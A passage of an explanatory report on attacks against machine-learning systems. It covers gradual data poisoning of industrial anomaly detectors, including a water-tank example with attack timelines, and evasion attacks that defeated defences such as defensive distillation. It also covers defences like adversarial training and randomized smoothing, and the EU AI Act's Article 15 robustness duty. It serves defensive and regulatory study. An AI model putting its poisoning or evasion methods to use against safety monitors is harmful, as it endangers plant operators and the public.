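The result also reversed an earlier finding. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), an autoencoder resisted all ten SWaT attacks tested. Weakened versions of four attacks got through at first, but lowering the threshold stopped one, and adding two related signals to the model, such as the state of a valve or pump, stopped the other three. This suggested that physical constraints protect the detector, because a false water level has to agree with the valves and flows around it.

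For two of those three attacks, the detector in the later study used the same four signals, and poisoning succeeded in 15 of 16 tests. The two studies scaled the data differently and used attacks of different strengths, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, an engineer can't count on related signals to protect a model that is retrained on all of them together.

A working plant reacts to false data in ways that recordings can't capture. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore reports attacks on a simulated chemical plant with 20 active controllers. The controllers responded to the false data by changing other signals, which could set off the alarm or shut the plant down too early. The researchers therefore trained two extra models, one to predict the plant's reaction and one to predict a shutdown.

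With this help they hid all four attacks they tried, using 4 to 11 poisoned samples each. The detector had raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack without poison. After poisoning, it raised none for three of the attacks and 71 for the fourth, too late to give operators useful warning. The attacker's knowledge of the detector also mattered. In separate tests on artificial signals, poison designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 attempts against a detector with a different network design.

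### Frozen or adaptive

A plant could prevent such attacks by never retraining the detector, but then ordinary drift would cause false alarms. If the normal level in the example rose by 1 mm a day, the alarm would go off constantly after 50 days, and the staff would probably start to ignore it.

*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) tested how well a website-attack detector works without retraining. When three new types of attack appeared, its F1 score (the measure used earlier for spotting false medical reports, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.905 to 0.465. On a final test with old and new types, the unretrained detector scored 0.596, compared with 0.695 after retraining on new data only and 0.811 after retraining on old and new data together. The arrival of new attack types is a far more abrupt change than wear on a pump, but the results suggest that keeping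 old data can improve accuracy as well as slow down an attacker.

If the alarm is retrained only occasionally, from archived recordings, attacks can end up in the training data labelled as normal. A hacker could cause this by tampering with the archive, and an employee could do it by mislabelling a file. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) mixed recordings of attacks into supposedly normal SWaT training data. Unlike the gradual poison, these recordings didn't have to get past an alarm first.

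Adding poisoned data equal to 1% of the normal data cut the F1 score of an autoencoder that examines sequences of readings from 0.881 to 0.440. Four simpler statistical detectors never lost more than 0.068, even at 10%. With clean data, however, the two most accurate of these four missed about 30% of attacks, and the autoencoder missed 20%. This comparison is approximate because the autoencoder's test counted attacks by 30-reading windows instead of single readings. A plant that chose the detector with the best score on clean data would have picked one of the models more vulnerable to poisoning.

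An adaptive detector would be safer if operators could distinguish drift from poisoning. In May 2025, US security agencies and their partners published guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. According to CPO Magazine, the guidance says that drift reduces accuracy slowly, while poisoning causes sudden spikes in problems. That rule may catch a careless attacker, but the poison in the tank example is as gradual as drift.

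Software that detects drift may not help either. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested such software on models that monitor networks of connected devices. In one test with a poisoning rate of 40%, only one of 24 drift alerts coincided with a poisoned sample. An attacker can also target the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used alongside them, so testing the classifier alone is not enough.

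Developers have paid little attention to this problem. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that developers had designed and evaluated drift-adaptation methods only for accuracy on clean data. In its own tests, making a malware detector robust to one type of attack did not protect it against another.

### Slowing the attack and limiting its effect

The table uses the tank example to compare the benefits and drawbacks of several remedies. The attack column assumes that the true level stays at 500 mm, and the last column assumes no attack and a true level that rises by 1 mm a day.

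| Updating rule | Days until a false 800 mm passes | Effect of a real rise of 1 mm a day |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | Never | Constant alarms after 50 days |
| Retrain every night | 50 | No false alarms |
| Retrain every night, but move the mean by at most 2 mm | 125 | No false alarms |
| Wait 30 days before using new readings | About 220 | No false alarms, but only 10 mm of margin left |
| Take half of each night's data from a fixed, trusted set | Never | Constant alarms after 90 days |

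Limiting how much each update can change the alarm slows the attack but does not stop it. The limit also makes the alarm slower to adapt to sudden but harmless changes, such as a new pump, unless an engineer approves an exception.

A 30-day delay is surprisingly effective because the attacker can't build on a false reading until the software has learned from it. The delay also gives staff time to find the faulty sensor during routine maintenance and discard its data. The drawback is that the alarm is always a month behind changes at the plant.

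Trusted reference data can stop the attack altogether. Every night the false readings pull the mean up and the trusted ones pull it back towards 500 mm. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, the mean can never rise by more than

m·ν / (1 − ν).

With half the data trusted, that is 50 mm, so the alarm level never exceeds 600 mm. Kloft and Laskov proved more generally that capping the attacker's share of the data limits the attacker's gain. But a single false sensor supplies all the new readings for its tank, so the trusted data must come from elsewhere, such as staff who measure the level by hand. Staff also have to renew the trusted data as the plant changes, or false alarms will return.

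NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends checking data whenever new material enters a model, recording where the data came from and digitally signing every revision. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the data is accurate. If an attacker tampers with the sensor itself, every false reading may still carry a valid signature.

Kravchik and his co-authors also found that lowering the detector's threshold and lengthening its sequence each made poisoning harder. On the SWaT data, the threshold could drop from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths also helped. For one attack on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to fool the first detector alone, 5 to fool the second alone and 62 to fool both at once.

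Physical checks are useful because they don't depend on what the model has learned. In one of the SWaT attacks, the reported level rises by 1 mm every second. In a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres, that would take 2 litres of extra water per second, which flow meters could easily confirm or rule out. The same check would probably miss the slow poisoning that comes first, since a step of 5 mm a day is only 10 litres of water.

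A float switch that cuts off the inflow when the tank is nearly full offers simpler protection, because false training data can't change the height at which it works. In the simulated chemical plant, fixed safety limits still shut the process down after the poisoned detector failed to give a useful warning. The attacker wanted a shutdown, and it would be expensive, but it kept the equipment within its safe range.

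Such a check has to be independent in practice. Kravchik and his co-authors point out that backup sensors often share a location, a level of protection and a supplier with the main one, so an attacker who can reach one may be able to reach them all. The check also has to stay enabled when operators install AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency and its partners published in December 2025, lists bypassed safety processes among the risks. But a float switch acts only at its limit, so a plant needs another way to detect attacks that stay within the limits, such as one that slightly raises the dose of a treatment chemical.

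## The robustness duty in the EU AI Act and what defences can show

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to resist attacks like these. Some high-risk systems are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that need an outside assessment before sale (Annex I). Others serve sensitive purposes such as hiring, education or law enforcement (Annex III).

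### What Article 15 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers, the companies that put systems on the market, must design them to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no figures, but the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, but it does not specify how to measure these, so a hospital may be unable to compare two companies' statements.

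In its impact assessment, the Commission accepted that companies would want their products to work even without a law, but justified requirements such as robustness as a way to make substandard companies improve, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025).

Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately. For robustness, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. For cybersecurity, the system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model poisoning", which here means tampering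 with pre-trained components used in training.

The Act therefore treats most of what researchers call adversarial robustness as cybersecurity, as Nolte and colleagues point out. The same error can fall under either heading, depending on whether someone caused it deliberately. A striped fence that confuses a stereo camera is a robustness problem, but it becomes a cybersecurity problem if someone projects the stripes to cause the error. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate causes, which makes the boundary harder to apply.

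Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This rule arguably covers the water plant's alarm, because the alarm's output determines which readings it later learns from. If an attacker feeds it false readings, the rule on data poisoning applies too. Article 15 requires "appropriate mitigation measures" but doesn't specify a remedy, such as a cap on each update.

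### Which systems must comply, and when

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready, but left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. The EU published the Omnibus on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later.

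| System | Place in the Act | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a public water supply | Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| AI medical device that needs an outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | August 2, 2028, possibly with limits |
| Machine with an AI safety component | Annex I, Section B | Not directly, but matching machinery rules are due by August 2, 2028 |
| Car with an AI safety component | Annex I, Section B | Not directly, and matching rules have no fixed date |

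Weather forecasting is on neither list. The plant's alarm may also fall outside the Act, because a recital (an explanatory passage) excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

Article 15 applies directly to medical devices, but the Commission can reduce its requirements where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify those cases by August 2, 2027. Software that reads scans might then meet part of its robustness duty through medical-device law. Software that only saves a doctor time does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health.

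The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into its vehicle laws "in due course". Carmakers already have to follow separate cybersecurity rules, but Article 15's list of machine learning attacks doesn't yet bind them, even though much of the published research on physical attacks concerns driving.

Systems already on sale before the deadlines are exempt until their design changes significantly, and new units of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. The rule does not specify whether a system that retrains itself every night still has the same design.

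Some providers can also use the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets general security rules for products with digital elements. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers that part. The first European standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on November 18, 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

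### Missing standards

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, which doesn't guarantee that the company's models are robust.

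The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 covers adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 12, 2027 as the publication date. Publication alone will not be enough, because the European Commission first reviews each standard against the Act, according to its *General FAQ*.

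The position on robustness is less clear. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg, includes no robustness standard among the major European projects. An earlier Portail Qualité list included a draft on accuracy and robustness, but a draft on transparency now has that draft's number. International standards for assessing the robustness of neural networks exist, but following them does not by itself create the legal presumption of conformity.

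These committees will largely decide what "appropriate" means in practice, and outsiders have trouble following their work. In November 2026, the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make their work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Training a model on attacks

Until the standards are available, a provider has to choose its own evidence of robustness. Vassilev and colleagues identify three kinds of defence against adversarial examples that have held up under scrutiny: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification.

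Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to fool it, with their correct labels. It tries to solve a min-max problem:

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(w; x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here w stands for the model's weights, x for a training picture, y for its label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. The inner part finds the change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. As the weights change, the worst attack changes too, so training has to alternate between the two steps.

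Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with PGD. Seven PGD steps require seven gradient calculations and updating the weights requires an eighth, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for the normally trained network of Ilyas and colleagues. But the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% correctly under the strongest attack in the earlier table.

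A small example shows why a model that resists attacks can be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a picture has one obvious feature that gives the right label 90% of the time and 400 faint features. Each faint feature points towards the right label by 0.1 on average, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. The average of all 400 has a standard deviation of only 1/√400 = 0.05, so its expected value of 0.1 is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it gives the right label 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every faint feature by 0.2 the wrong way, the expected value becomes −0.1 and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A model that ignores the faint features stays 90% accurate under this attack but is 7.7 percentage points less accurate when nobody attacks.

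This creates an awkward incentive under Article 15. A buyer who compares only the declared accuracy would choose the fragile model.

Results have improved since 2017, but in 2024 the best published networks still classified only about 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, with the same limit of 8 brightness steps, compared with about 94% without an attack. The improvement came mainly from larger networks and far more training pictures, many of them computer-generated. Newer networks may do better. CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and attacks generally get easier as resolution rises.

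A better attack could still lower these scores, and training against faint pixel changes gives no assurance against stickers or hidden text.

### Proofs for small changes

Randomized smoothing offers certified robustness, a proof that no change below a stated size alters the output for a given input. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the most common answer has probability p, and p is more than one half, the combined answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change is shorter than

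R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The length of a change is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). Φ⁻¹ converts a probability p into a number of standard deviations, which is 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The proof considers the classifier that a given change would hurt most. That classifier separates "stop" from everything else with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the "stop" side, the original picture must lie 2.33σ from the boundary. After a change of length r, the probability of "stop" is still at least

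Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half until r reaches R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a change of length 0.5 lowers the probability to 91% at worst, and R is about 1.16.

This radius is small for a large picture. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 inputs of a 224-by-224 colour image, alters each input by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three-quarters of one brightness step. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of the picture. If it changes every value it covers by half the brightness range, the change has a length of about 43. This is 37 times the certified radius, so the proof does not apply to it.

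More noise increases the radius only while the classifier can still recognise the picture. To cover every change of up to 8 brightness steps per input, R would have to be 12.2. With p = 0.99, that requires σ = 5.2, which is noise five times as large as the whole range from black to white.

The developer also has to estimate p by sampling. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this gives:

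| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Certified radius | The same change spread over 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.5 brightness steps |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.8 brightness steps |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.3 brightness steps |

Running the classifier a thousand times more often increases the radius only about 2.5 times. Each certificate also covers only one picture. To get the largest radius in the table for every picture, a car taking 20 pictures a second would have to run its classifier two million times a second. In practice, a provider would certify a set of test pictures and report what share passed. That share is evidence about similar pictures, but it doesn't prove that the next one is protected.

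Vassilev and colleagues describe an improvement in which a diffusion model removes the added noise before a standard, highly accurate classifier labels the picture. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify correct answers for 71% of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, against changes of length up to 0.5. That length is equivalent to a third of a brightness step per input at the resolution used here.

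Formal verification calculates the range of outputs that a network can produce for a whole set of inputs. It needs no random samples, but it is slow, scales poorly to large networks and supports only some of the operations that they use. The earlier test with slanted images shows how quickly such a method can become unable to give an answer.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most other defences have no proof, so the evidence for them is only as good as the attacks testers have tried. A well-known example is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and several colleagues proposed in 2015. They reported that it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from about 95% to less than 0.5%.

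The defence changes how a network converts its scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The "temperature" T is normally 1. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, and then sets T back to 1. Training at T = 100 makes the network's scores about 100 times larger than usual, and they stay large when T returns to 1. If the winning score would normally have led by 5, it now leads by 500. The runner-up's probability is then about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it cannot find which way to change the input.

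The defence barely increased the images' distance from the decision boundary. Within a year, Carlini and David Wagner computed gradients from the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities, and their attacks succeeded 100% of the time.

Other defences failed in similar ways. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defeated methods hid the gradient, so attackers used an approximation instead. Later work showed that reliably detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that resists them.

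Researchers now expect adaptive evaluation, in which testers know the defence and design an attack against it. Such testing is difficult to write into a standard. A fixed list of attacks gives every provider the same test and pass mark, but providers can tune their products to pass, and attackers can read the list too. An adaptive test is more realistic, but its result depends on the testers' skill and how long they keep trying. A standard could specify the testers' knowledge, access and time, which would at least make the results comparable.

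Vassilev and colleagues conclude that building models that resist evasion while staying accurate remains an open problem. All three surviving defences trade accuracy for robustness and require extra computing. The outlook is worse for some kinds of poisoning, because a theoretical result shows that no defence can always succeed when an attacker targets a whole group of similar inputs, such as patients in one age group. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect a model, offers some protection but may also lower accuracy. The NIST taxonomy does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

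### Certifying the model or testing the whole system

A provider can try to prove that its model resists small input changes, or it can test the whole system and limit the harm from the model's errors.

The main advantage of a certificate is that it holds against every attack within its limit, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Other people can check it, and a company that supplies one model to many manufacturers can reuse the result. It is most useful where something forces attackers to keep their changes small, as quality control does for weather observations. A person with a sticker faces no such constraint. Certificates also don't cover false documents in a clinical library or altered code on a graphics card.

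The case for the system-level approach is that harm comes from what a system does, not from a model's score. The approach also fits Article 15 more closely, since the article regulates whole systems and explicitly allows backups and fail-safe plans. A float switch in a water tank or a GPS rule in a car can prevent harm even after an attack fools the model.

If a system test runs n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show fewer than one failure in 100,000 encounters at that confidence, a carmaker would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The result would cover only the conditions tested, and an attacker will look for others. Each software update may also make earlier results obsolete. Safety rules can cause errors, such as needless braking, and human reviewers often accept wrong advice.

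A provider can also combine the two approaches, but the gain shrinks if one attack can defeat both. For most physical attacks, limiting harm at the system level is the stronger basis for a safety case, because current certificates cover changes far smaller than those attackers make. A certificate is still useful supporting evidence if the provider explains which real attacks it covers.

Article 15 doesn't specify how to weigh the two kinds of evidence. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act sets requirements for systems while most research tests models, and that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. A defence might pass every known test when a product goes on sale and fail a year later, as defensive distillation did. The duty to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle suggests that the provider would then have to respond, but the article doesn't specify how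 quickly, or whether the provider would have to withdraw the product.

It is also unclear who counts as an attacker. A training contractor who plants a backdoor had permission to handle the model, so the phrase "unauthorised third parties" may not fit. Someone who puts up a genuine stop sign in the wrong place is unauthorised, but a car that obeys the sign is working as designed, so it is debatable whether that person has exploited a vulnerability.

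The biggest open question is what level of protection is "appropriate". One provider could offer a proof that covers changes of less than one brightness step, and another could offer a fragile model with an independent emergency stop. Both could argue that they comply with Article 15, and its wording alone would not settle which is right.
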